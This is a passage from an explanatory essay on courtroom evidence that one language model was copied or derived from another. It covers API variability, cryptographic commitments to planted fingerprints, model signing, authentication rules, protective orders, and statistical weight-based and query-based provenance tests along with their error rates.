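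Sometimes the provider substitutes another model entirely. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One was at Together AI, whose public changelog confirmed it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. A test spanning that date would have mixed replies from two models under one name.

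Replies can also change while the weights stay the same. Three times in 2025, Grok's replies on X changed because someone had altered its system prompt, the standing instructions a provider adds to each conversation. That year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak, and nobody identified the problem for weeks. A provider may also route requests to different servers or to a smaller model when it is busy.

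A model can also give different replies to the same prompt, because software normally picks each token partly by chance. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, but the replies often still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference that results can change which one is picked, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. In one test, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different replies, which agreed for the first 102 tokens, according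 to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*.

For these reasons, an opposing expert who repeats the test a month later may get different results, even if both experts are honest, or may be unable to repeat it at all. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began refusing requests sent through the intermediary OpenRouter that asked its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens, which would have stopped any test there that relied on one-token replies.

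An examiner can reduce the problem by sending each prompt many times and reporting the spread of the replies. They can also check whether the model changed during the test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection* describes a method that uses prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, because a very small change to the weights will usually break the tie. The researchers found at least one such prompt at 78% of 131 endpoints. They monitored each endpoint with up to five of these prompts and estimated that hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year, so an examiner could easily afford to run the check before and after every session. A steady result would support the claim that one model answered throughout, although it wouldn't identify the model.

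The better solution is for the court to order the defendant to keep a copy of the weights, system prompt and serving software as they were on the day of the test, so that an expert can repeat the test under controlled conditions. Thinking Machines describes how to write serving software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the load, which removes this source of variation.

### Fixing secrets in advance

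An accuser may claim that two years ago it trained its model to give a strange reply to a strange prompt, and then show that the suspect model gives the same reply. The match alone doesn't show that the suspect model derives from the accuser's, because the accuser could have queried the suspect model until it gave an odd reply and then trained its own model to match. The defendant will want proof that the accuser chose the prompt and reply before querying the suspect model.

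A hash can supply this proof without revealing the secret. Before releasing the source model, the developer writes a file with the prompt, the expected reply and the hash of the weights. It adds a long random string so nobody can discover the contents by hashing likely guesses. It then publishes the file's hash or deposits it with a service that records the time. In court, the developer reveals the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the dated record. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A developer with several planted prompts should commit to each separately, because a prompt is of little use once the defendant has seen it.

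Comparisons that don't use a planted mark also need a commitment. The accuser can't choose its prompts before the suspect model exists, but it can deposit the prompts, control models, scoring method and threshold before its first recorded query. The defendant may still suspect that the accuser practiced beforehand, and the service's account logs may help settle whether it did.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a judge would check. The source model and the suspect model must both respond to the secret inputs as claimed. The commitment must match the accuser's model and inputs, and its timestamp must be earlier than that of any commitment the defendant made for the suspect model. The researchers added the timestamp themselves. Most of the 16 schemes they surveyed didn't explicitly call for one, and some had no commitment at all.

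A timestamp prevents an accuser from inventing a mark after studying the suspect model, but the accuser can still choose, in advance, inputs to which many unrelated models respond in the same way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this with image classifiers, and their false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same attack with a fingerprint registered at a trusted third party. Testing control models guards against these manufactured matches. An accuser could also deposit many commitments and reveal only the one that worked, so the defendant should ask for a list of every deposit.

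### Signed models as dated records

Some developers already publish hashes of their models as a security measure. In model signing, a developer lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the list and that the files haven't changed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation that covers weights, configuration files and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so a company could publish the signed list while keeping its weights secret.

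Adoption has started but is patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models at upload. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims for tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, and Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources and hardware.

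The date of a signature matters most to a court, but an ordinary signature doesn't prove it because the signer can set the computer's clock to any time. Sigstore, a free service that the format supports, records each signature in a public log with the time. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs models this way. A log entry from before the suspect model existed would be good evidence that the accuser already had those exact weights.

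A signature wouldn't prove that the accuser trained the model. One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is the catalog page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA is open about this, but a thief could sign a stolen model just as easily. A signature also covers only the files the developer signed. As Liu and Tsai point out, many people run a quantized version made by somebody else, which the original signature doesn't cover.

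### Authenticating the record

To authenticate an item under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. This standard is lower than Rule 702's, and a witness who downloaded the files or ran the queries can often meet it by describing what they did.

A party can also authenticate evidence under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result", but parties seldom do. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions since 2020 that discussed the rule, and the party offering the evidence had used it in only two. The essay criticizes the rule for mixing authenticity with reliability, and its examples show how this can hurt a careless party. One court in New York refused to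 rule in advance that spreadsheets of encrypted messages were admissible, because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origins or reliability.

Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since December 2017, let a party authenticate evidence with a written certification by a qualified person instead of calling a witness. The party must give notice so the other side can object. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if the system is accurate. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives the contents of a website and data from an app as examples, and a log of prompts and replies looks similar. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data authenticated by "a process of digital identification", as quoted in *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*. This usually means matching hashes, so the rule suits weight files.

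The certification has to address the system that recorded the data. A federal court in Mississippi rejected a certification for data on a UPS truck's movements because it didn't cover the accuracy of the recording process. For an interface log, the qualified person should explain how the logging software captured each exchange and how they checked it, but they can't certify which model was running on the defendant's server.

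A certified log also does not authenticate the results that an expert's software computes from it. The Texas Law Review essay cites a New York case in which the court suggested that an algorithm's output would need an expert report but the underlying data would not. It makes sense to divide the evidence the same way here, with a certification for the files and replies and an expert under Rule 702 for the similarity score.

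### When the weights are secret

A defendant will often object that its weights are among its most valuable secrets. Courts have long dealt with similar objections about source code. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees a trade secret and how. The federal court in Northern California publishes a model protective order for highly sensitive cases. It lets approved reviewers read source code on a secured computer in a secured room without internet access. They can request limited printouts but can't copy the code to another device.

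Weights need different terms because a person can't learn anything by reading them. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up about two terabytes, and the expert has to analyze them with software. The order should therefore specify which programs the expert may bring, what hardware the defendant must provide and which results may leave the room. A similarity score for each layer reveals very little about the weights. The order should also bar the defendant from watching the expert work, since the scripts may contain the accuser's secret prompts.

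If both models are secret, neither company will want the other's expert to have its weights. A neutral expert could receive both sets. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows a judge to appoint one, and the parties can still cross-examine the expert and call their own. *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a software copyright case, is a good precedent. The trial judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, to help compare two programs. The main drawbacks are that few people are qualified to compare models, many of them have ties to AI companies, and a jury may defer to a court's own expert more than the method deserves.

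In recent copyright cases, OpenAI let the New York Times and other newspapers search its training data on virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their saved work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said they had to redo a large part as a result. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. An expert who inspects weights on a defendant's computer should insist on an encrypted backup of the results, with hashes, that the defendant can't alter or delete.

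## Comparing weights when both models can be inspected

With both weight files available, an expert can ask whether the two models began training from the same random numbers. The weights of unrelated models shouldn't match position by position, both because the models started from different random numbers and because many parts of a model have no natural order.

### Why unrelated models don't line up

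Each layer of a typical language model contains thousands of hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and combines the results into a signal. Another set of weights determines how that signal affects the rest of the model. Llama 2 7B, a small public model from Meta, has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden units in each.

Swapping two of these units, say unit 12 and unit 7,340, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the model's answers. Two separately trained models may both learn a unit that responds to dates, but it could be unit 12 in one and unit 7,340 in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts a unit's weights but doesn't move the unit, so a model's descendants keep its units in the same order unless someone deliberately rearranges them.

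### The permutation test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues built a statistical test on this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models' weights are independent. This is true if both developers drew their starting weights separately, even if they then trained on the same data in the same way.

To test models A and B, the expert:

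- measures how close A's weights are to B's;
- shuffles A's hidden units at random, moving each unit's weights with it, so that the shuffled copy still behaves exactly like A;
- measures how close the shuffled copy is to B, and repeats this with many different shuffles;
- counts how many shuffled copies are at least as close to B as A is.

If the models are unrelated, A's real order is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled copies in closeness to B. If one model derives from the other, the real order should be much closer to B than the shuffled ones. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled copies at least as close to B as the real order, divided by one plus the total number of shuffled copies.

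Suppose each model has three hidden units with one weight each. A's weights are 2, −1 and 5. B's are 2.1, −0.9 and 4.8, and C's are 4, 1.5 and −2. The table gives the distance from each ordering of A's weights to the weights of B and C, measured as the sum of the three squared differences.

| Order of A's weights | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 5 (real order) | 0.06 | 59.25 |
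| 2, 5, −1 | 68.46 | 17.25 |
| −1, 2, 5 | 18.06 | 74.25 |
| −1, 5, 2 | 52.26 | 53.25 |
| 5, 2, −1 | 50.46 | 2.25 |
| 5, −1, 2 | 16.26 | 23.25 |

None of the five shuffled orders is as close to B as the real order is, so the p-value for B is 1/6, or about 0.17. Four of them are closer to C than the real order is, so the p-value for C is 5/6. One shuffled order is quite close to C, but this doesn't count as a match because the test checks whether the real order is unusually close compared with the shuffled ones.

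With three units the p-value can't go below 1/6, however good the match. Real models have so many units that the expert can't try every order and tries a random sample instead. With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100.

### When the p-value is exact

An exact p-value means the test's false positive rate is known in advance, so unrelated models would produce a p-value of 0.01 or lower 1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove this under two assumptions about model A. Its random starting weights must not favor any ordering of the hidden units, and its training must treat all the units alike. Standard methods meet both conditions. A developer could violate the second by making units train at different speeds depending on their position.

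The proof requires no assumptions about model B's training. If model A is the accuser's, the accuser can establish both assumptions from its own training code. This is an advantage in court because the accuser does not have to rely on the defendant's account of the suspect model, which is likely to be disputed.

In unusual cases, two models can have the same starting weights without copying. Software generates these weights from a number called the seed, so two companies that used the same public code, architecture and seed could start from identical weights. A defendant who offers this explanation should be able to support it with training records.

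### What the permutation test found

Each extra shuffle takes computing time, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version. For each layer, software pairs every hidden unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. The expert can have it compare the units' weights or the signals they produce when both models process the same text. The software then checks whether the pairs are in order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on. A standard formula turns the agreement in each layer into a p-value, and Fisher's method combines these p-values.

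The researchers tried these tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The models came from six separate starting points, and their histories were public. The tests detected all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. With the faster version, every related pair had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, which is about the smallest number the software could represent. P-values this small rule out coincidence if the assumptions hold, but they don't rule out ordinary mistakes, such as an expert loading the same file twice.

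One of the related models, Llemma, is a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through training on 750 billion more tokens, 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The p-value for Llemma and Llama 2 was still below the smallest number the software could represent. Llama 2 7B and the original Llama 7B have the same architecture and come from the same company, but their p-values were between 0.25 and 0.98 on the three versions of the test.

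The researchers also compared the models' next-token predictions, but these were a poor guide to ancestry. CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed from Llama 2 more than two unrelated models did. Earlier researchers had found the raw distance between weights unreliable too, because related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. The permutation test used the same kind of distance and worked, probably because it compares each pair of models with shuffled versions of itself instead of applying one cutoff to every pair.

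The test also showed that Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B. The p-value for that pair was too small to represent, while two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

### Matching units by their signals

The permutation test requires both models to have the same architecture, and a defendant can defeat it by shuffling the suspect model's hidden units after fine-tuning. The shuffled model works just as well, but its units no longer line up with the source model's. A high p-value therefore doesn't clear a defendant who had a reason to hide the model's origin.

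Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which I'll call activation matching, to deal with both problems. In Llama and many similar models, each hidden unit computes two signals, known as "gate" and "up", and multiplies them together. Anyone who moves a unit has to move the weights for both signals, or the model will stop working properly. The test uses this in four steps:

- The expert runs the same text through both models and records both signals for every hidden unit in a layer.
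- Software pairs the units of the two models using only the gate signals.
- It pairs them again using only the up signals.
- It measures how well the two sets of pairs agree.

If unit 7,340 in the suspect model came from unit 12 in the source model, the gate and up signals should both pair those two units. In unrelated models, there is no particular reason for two units with similar gate signals to have similar up signals too. Shuffling the units doesn't affect the comparison because each unit's two signals move together. The comparison also works when the models have different numbers of units and layers.

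However, nobody has proved that the result is an exact p-value. Two unrelated models might, for instance, both have units that respond strongly to punctuation in both signals, so both pairings would match those units even though the models share no ancestry. In practice, the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and every related pair scored below the smallest number the software could represent. But the 141 pairs all come from the same six starting points, so they are weaker evidence about the error rate than 141 independent comparisons would be.

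They also tried a harder case, in which two models shared the architecture of OLMo, an open research model, and the same dataset, but differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Activation matching gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at four points during training. The last is significant under the common 0.05 cutoff, but one low value out of four isn't surprising, and it was far from the values for related models. The comparison stopped after 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 trained on. An opposing expert could fairly ask whether two commercial models trained on the same data for a hundred times as long would look equally unrelated.

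The researchers then tried to defeat the test by replacing one layer's hidden units with twice as many new ones, trained from random weights to imitate the old ones. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers of Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Even the weakest match among the replaced layers had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶.

If the architectures match, it makes sense for an accuser to run the permutation test first, because its error rate is backed by a proof. Activation matching can then address the possibility of shuffling. An expert who reports the activation-matching result as a p-value should explain that experiments, rather than a proof, support calling it that, or the other side will point this out on cross-examination.

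### Tracing individual layers

Activation matching can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so an expert can sometimes show which parts a developer reused. Meta has said it made Llama 3.2 3B and 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the large model with every layer of the small ones and counted a result below 0.0001 as a match.

All 28 layers of the 3B model matched a layer of the 8B model, in the same order. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match, so Meta had apparently removed every sixth layer, starting with layer 11. If the results of the 896 comparisons behave like p-values, the expected number of false matches is less than one, so 28 matches in order can't plausibly be an accident.

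The test matched 13 of the 1B model's 16 layers. It found no match for layers 12, 13 and 14, although the spacing of the matched layers suggests that these three came from layers 24, 27 and 30 of the source model. So a layer may derive from the source model even if the test finds no match.

This kind of detail can also reveal partial copying. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that reuses some parts of Mistral 7B. The researchers applied the faster permutation test to separate parts of its first layer and found strong matches in some, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for one set of weights, but 0.52 and 0.72 for two others. If a dispute is about how much of a model the defendant took, results for separate parts are more useful than one overall score.

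### HuRef

Other methods produce a similarity score instead of a p-value, and the expert has to learn from control models what counts as a high score. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) first treated all of a model's weights as one long list and compared the lists' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ten descendants of the original Llama 7B scored at least 0.995 against it, while four separately trained models of the same size scored between 0.01 and 0.015.

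To test whether further training could hide the relationship, they also fine-tuned Llama while penalizing similarity to its original weights. By the time the cosine similarity had fallen to 0.97, the model's average score on a set of standard tests had dropped from about 62 to 40. Pushing the similarity lower reduced the model to guessing.

Directly rearranging the weights lowers the similarity without this damage. HuRef therefore multiplies certain groups of weights together so that the rearrangements cancel out. Suppose a model uses two weights, 6 and 2, only through their product. Someone could change them to 3 and 4 to disguise the model, but the product would still be 12. HuRef computes such products from whole tables of weights and the numbers that represent rare tokens. On this measure, Llama's descendants scored between 0.91 and 1, and the unrelated models at most 0.03.

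Zhu and colleagues found a rearrangement that HuRef doesn't cancel. It rotates the numbers passed between layers and changes the scaling weights to compensate. Disguised copies of Llama 2 and its descendants scored between 0.03 and 0.16 on HuRef's three measures, which overlaps with the scores of unrelated models, but activation matching still detected the copies.

HuRef turns a model's fingerprint into a picture of a dog. Related models produce similar dogs, so members of the public can compare models without seeing the weights. Xu and colleagues add that the method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it calculated a fingerprint correctly while keeping the underlying data secret. That could help when neither side wants to hand over its model. I think the pictures should not be shown to a jury, because a resemblance between two dogs doesn't indicate how often unrelated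 models would produce pictures that similar.

### REEF

To apply the method in *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the expert runs the same 200 statements through both models and records the internal signals at one layer. For each model, software works out which statements produce similar signals. It then compares the two patterns using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a score from 0 to 1. The models can have different sizes, and shuffling a model's units doesn't change the score.

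Llama 2 7B and its descendants had an average similarity of 0.96 across layers, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. At layer 18, used in the study's later experiments, the averages were 0.997 and 0.22.

Later results are less encouraging. *SELF*, a 2025 paper about a rival method, reports that REEF often labels independent models as derived. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a new run of REEF on 34 models, in which it ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. That is useful for narrowing down the possible sources, but REEF shouldn't decide a lawsuit by itself when it ranked the wrong model first in seven of 22 cases.

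A likely reason is that REEF measures how a model organizes information, and unrelated models can learn to organize it in similar ways. If two companies train on much the same web pages, their models may both group statements about medicine together. The permutation test avoids this problem because shared data does not lead two models to put their hidden units in the same order.

### SELF and newer methods

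*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compares models without using any text. It multiplies two tables of weights from a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token affects the others. It then calculates the products' singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a table stretches whatever it is applied to. Shuffling or mixing the weights in the usual ways doesn't change these numbers.

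The main advantage of a method that uses only the weights in a dispute is that the accuser has no inputs to choose. Zhang, Xu and Zheng report that a dishonest accuser can raise HuRef's score for two unrelated models by carefully picking the input tokens. Even with a weights-only method, the accuser could still choose convenient control models.

Summaries of this kind also discard information about position, which can lead to false matches. Chen, Shang and Liu (*Who Built This Model?*, 2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models and found that models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, have very similar singular values. This is useful for their aim of recognizing a model's family as well as its direct relatives, but it is a problem for an accuser because similar training recipes can produce similar singular values. If an engineer moves to a competitor and trains a new model in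 the old way, a fingerprint based on singular values might wrongly suggest that the weights were copied.

Chen and colleagues criticize another method, AWM, for giving low scores both to unrelated models and to different-sized models from one series. In court, a low score for two models from the same series would often be right, because models that a company trains separately don't derive from each other. Chen and colleagues also found overlapping scores with a method that compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, which resembles the evidence in the 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model.

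*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with HuRef, matches up the rearranged parts of the two models and then applies a version of CKA to their weights. It reports perfect results on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including models that developers had pruned or upcycled, and the calculation takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove accidental resemblance between models before comparing them. They multiply the weights leading into a layer's hidden units by the weights leading out, so the order of the units doesn't affect the result. Training seems to create a common pattern in this product in any model of this type, which makes unrelated models look slightly alike. In one experiment, subtracting the pattern reduced the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.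 When they compared Llama 2 7B with ten other public models, the chat version and Vicuna scored above 0.99, CodeLlama scored 0.34, and none of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The method works only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same width.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines four kinds of weight comparison in a public tool. The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes or so. In a test with 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs, it produced no false positives and identified the right parent every time. It can also return an inconclusive result, and its strongest positive finding is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. That wording would also suit an expert, because Rule 702 requires the conclusion to stay within what the method can support.

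### Which model came first, and a shared ancestor

None of these methods settles how two matching models are related. Thakur and Khoury say that their score is the same in both directions, so determining which model came first requires other information, such as release records. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a model's descendant from a model that only shares an ancestor with it.

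For example, suppose Mistral found that a competitor's model matched Miqu-70B and sued. The competitor could reply that it had started from Llama 2, which anyone could download, and that its model matched Miqu only because Miqu was also related to Llama 2. The p-value would be tiny whether or not that explanation was true.

An expert should therefore compare the suspect model with every public model that both sides might have used. If the suspect model and the accuser's model share an ancestor, the expert should then subtract its weights from both, which leaves only the changes made since. A suspect model built on the accuser's version should contain the accuser's changes as well as its own. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the changes from separate fine-tuning runs usually have almost nothing in common, so a strong overlap would be meaningful evidence of derivation.

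This approach can also work out what went into a merged model. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, it recovered the published proportions to within 0.011. In another test, it was given AlphaMonarch-7B, which was built from Monarch-7B, and a list of three possible parents. It attributed the model almost entirely to Monarch-7B, even though all of these models descended from Mistral 7B.

However, the answer depended on having the right list. When the researchers left out the true parent and included older ancestors, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 44%. They also warn that models fine-tuned on overlapping data can have similar changes, and the changes in two of Monarch's three ingredients correlated at 0.987. An expert who wants to use this method against a defendant should first test it on control models that other people fine-tuned from the same ancestor with similar data. If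 the shared ancestor is an undisclosed private model, the expert can't do the subtraction.

### Why distillation doesn't show up

Distillation copies no weights, so a student trained from new random weights counts as independent of its teacher under Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis. Thakur and Khoury tested such students with their own method, using small language models, and found no match. The distilled students scored an average of 0.002 against their teachers, and unrelated models scored 0.003.

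This makes weight comparison useful for telling the two kinds of copying apart. A strong match undermines a defendant's claim that it only learned from the other model's public answers. The lack of a match is no defense to an accusation of distillation, but the accuser will need other evidence to support that accusation.

Some students do inherit weights, because a developer can start the student with some of the teacher's weights and then train it on the teacher's output. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT2, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-2, as related to the original, and an adapted form of activation matching gave a result of about 10⁻⁶³. Comparing weights can therefore be useful to an expert even when a model's name or documentation describes it as "distilled".

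## Comparing behavior when the suspect model can only be queried

An accuser who can't inspect the suspect model's weights can still send it prompts and study the replies. Fine-tuning tends to change only part of a model's behavior, so a descendant should agree with its ancestor more often than an unrelated model would. But unrelated models also often agree with each other, so an expert has to show that the suspect model and its alleged ancestor agree more than unrelated models do.

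### Counting matching tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that uses only the first token of each reply. The expert:

- writes many unfinished sentences that could continue in different ways, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate";
- sends them to the suspect model, the source model and a set of control models, and records each model's most probable next token;
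- counts how often the suspect model's token matches the source model's, and how often it matches each control model's;
- tests, for each control separately, whether the source model's match rate is higher by more than chance would explain;
- reports derivation only if the source model beats every control.

Prompts with an obvious next word provide no evidence of derivation, because almost any model would follow "To be or not to" with "be". If the service picks tokens partly at random, the expert can send each prompt several times and use the most common first token.

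The controls show how often models agree when neither derives from the other. Among the small models that Nikolić and colleagues listed as separately trained, pairs gave the same token on 33% of prompts on average, and the most similar pair did so on 64%.

To compare two match rates, the expert uses a z-test, which divides the difference between them by how much such a difference typically varies by chance. The expert then converts the result, z, to a p-value. Because running many tests makes a false positive more likely, the researchers also apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With three controls and an overall limit of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/3, the next no higher than 0.05/2, and the largest no higher than 0.05. Since the source model has to beat every control anyway, the correction makes the test somewhat stricter than necessary.

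Suppose an expert sends 1,000 prompts, and the suspect model's answers match the source model's on 55% of them. The table shows invented results for three controls.

| Control | Match with suspect model | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 9.9 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.017 |
| B | 41% | 6.3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.025 |
| C | 50% | 2.2 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are within their limits, so the test indicates derivation. The defendant's expert might then add control D, a model trained on much the same data as the source model, that matches the suspect model on 53% of prompts. The p-value for D is 0.18, so the test no longer indicates derivation.

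The accuser's expert could respond by sending 10,000 prompts. If the match rates stay the same, the p-value for D drops to 0.002 and the test again indicates derivation, although the models haven't changed. The extra prompts only make it more certain that the suspect model agrees with the source model slightly more than with D, without showing why.

### How well it worked on public models

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. One benchmark contained ten well-known models and 100 fine-tuned descendants whose uploaders had declared their origin. The other contained 531 smaller models, of which 383 descended from one of 57 starting models. The researchers had to infer the ancestry of some of these from names, descriptions or similar weights, so some of the recorded ancestries may be wrong.

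With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the derivations the test reported were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the real derivations (its recall). A judge would ask for the false-positive rate, which is different from both numbers.

On the benchmark of smaller models, sending 2,000 prompts instead of 500 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The researchers attribute the lower precision to the larger sample, which picks up weak similarities that don't come from derivation.

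The choice of controls mattered much more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the benchmark of well-known models and below 10% on the other benchmark, which had many specialized models. If all the controls are general-purpose models, any two coding models will look suspiciously alike. An accuser should choose controls that do the same job as the source model, and the defendant should be able to add controls of its own.

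Precision came close to 100% when the researchers named one possible parent in advance. That resembles a lawsuit, in which the accuser names its own model, but the researchers picked the wrong parents at random. A real accuser chooses whom to sue because the two models seem alike, so even an innocent defendant's model would probably resemble the accuser's more than a randomly chosen model does. The result therefore probably overstates the method's precision in a real case.

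Selecting the prompts on which the known models disagree most gave similar accuracy with 500 prompts. The selected prompts aren't independent of one another, so the z-test's guarantee no longer applies. In most disputes it would be better to pay for the extra prompts than to defend the smaller set on cross-examination.

All of these results assume that the developer doesn't know about the test and doesn't try to defeat it. A defendant who had planned for a lawsuit might alter the model's output, and Nikolić and colleagues don't claim that their test would still work in that case.

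### Shared training data

The strongest evidence against match rates comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares two separately trained models from Pythia, a family of open research models. One was trained on a large public dataset called the Pile, and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The two models gave the same token on 79.8% of prompts. A fine-tuned descendant of the first model matched it on only 77.1%, and ten controls that Nikolić and colleagues had used matched it on 49 to 65%.

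A z-test against those controls gives a p-value of about 0.00001, even though neither model derives from the other. The prompts came from the Pile, which probably made the two models agree more than they would on new sentences. Even so, an expert who followed the procedure with those prompts and controls would have wrongly reported that one model derives from the other.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also cite results from an earlier method that gave two versions of Mistral 7B, which they describe as independent, a similarity score of 0.70. The first version's fine-tuned descendants all scored lower.

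The obvious remedy is to include a control model trained on the same data as the source model. For a commercial model, such a control may not exist unless the accuser trains one. Without it, a defendant who can show that both companies used the same large datasets can credibly attribute a high match rate to the shared data.

### A set of possible ancestors

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test a whole pool of candidate ancestors together and return a list instead of a yes or no. The procedure has four steps:

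- For every prompt, software measures how far each candidate's reply is from the suspect model's. In the simplest version, the distance is 0 if the first tokens match and 1 if they don't.
- It finds the candidate that is closest to the suspect model compared with the rest of the pool. It then shuffles each prompt's distances among the candidates and checks whether any candidate stands out as much as this one did. It repeats the shuffle 1,000 times.
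- If that happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, the closest candidate goes on the list, and the software tests the remaining ones in the same way.
- It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

The study used 100,000 prompts and 455 models with up to about 3 billion weights each. When a pool of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

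They also prove that, with enough prompts, the list will contain every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. This guarantee doesn't limit how often an unrelated model gets onto the list, which is the error that would hurt an innocent defendant, and it doesn't cover ancestors outside the pool.

The proof also defines "true ancestor" differently than a court would. It counts the candidates whose replies are closest on average to the suspect model's. An independent model trained on similar data would count if its replies were the closest. A grandparent usually wouldn't, because the researchers found that similarity fades with each generation. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers only similarity of behavior, and the evidence linking that similarity to descent comes from the experiments.

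In those experiments, adding candidates to the pool made the results worse when it contained only one true ancestor of the suspect model. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to other models from the ancestor's family, which are easy to mistake for it.

They propose using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score". It averaged more than 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and was close to zero when it did. A defendant might want to show a jury a high score, but it only means that no candidate stood out, which could also happen if the defendant had changed the model heavily. The name is also misleading, because infringement is a legal conclusion.

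In a lawsuit, the method may be most useful for finding innocent explanations, such as a public model both companies could have started from.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that avoids the problem of shared data. It relies on the traces that training text leaves in a language model, which are stronger for text the model saw later. A model therefore tends to give slightly higher probability to passages from late in its training than to earlier ones.

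Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and belongs to one training run. Another company could train on exactly the same data, but its model would have no reason to favor passages that came late in the accuser's order. To run the test, the accuser:

- takes a random sample of passages from its training data, with a record of when its model saw each one;
- obtains the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage;
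- adjusts for passages that are easy for any model to predict, using an unrelated model as a reference;
- calculates whether the passages with higher probabilities tend to come later in the training order.

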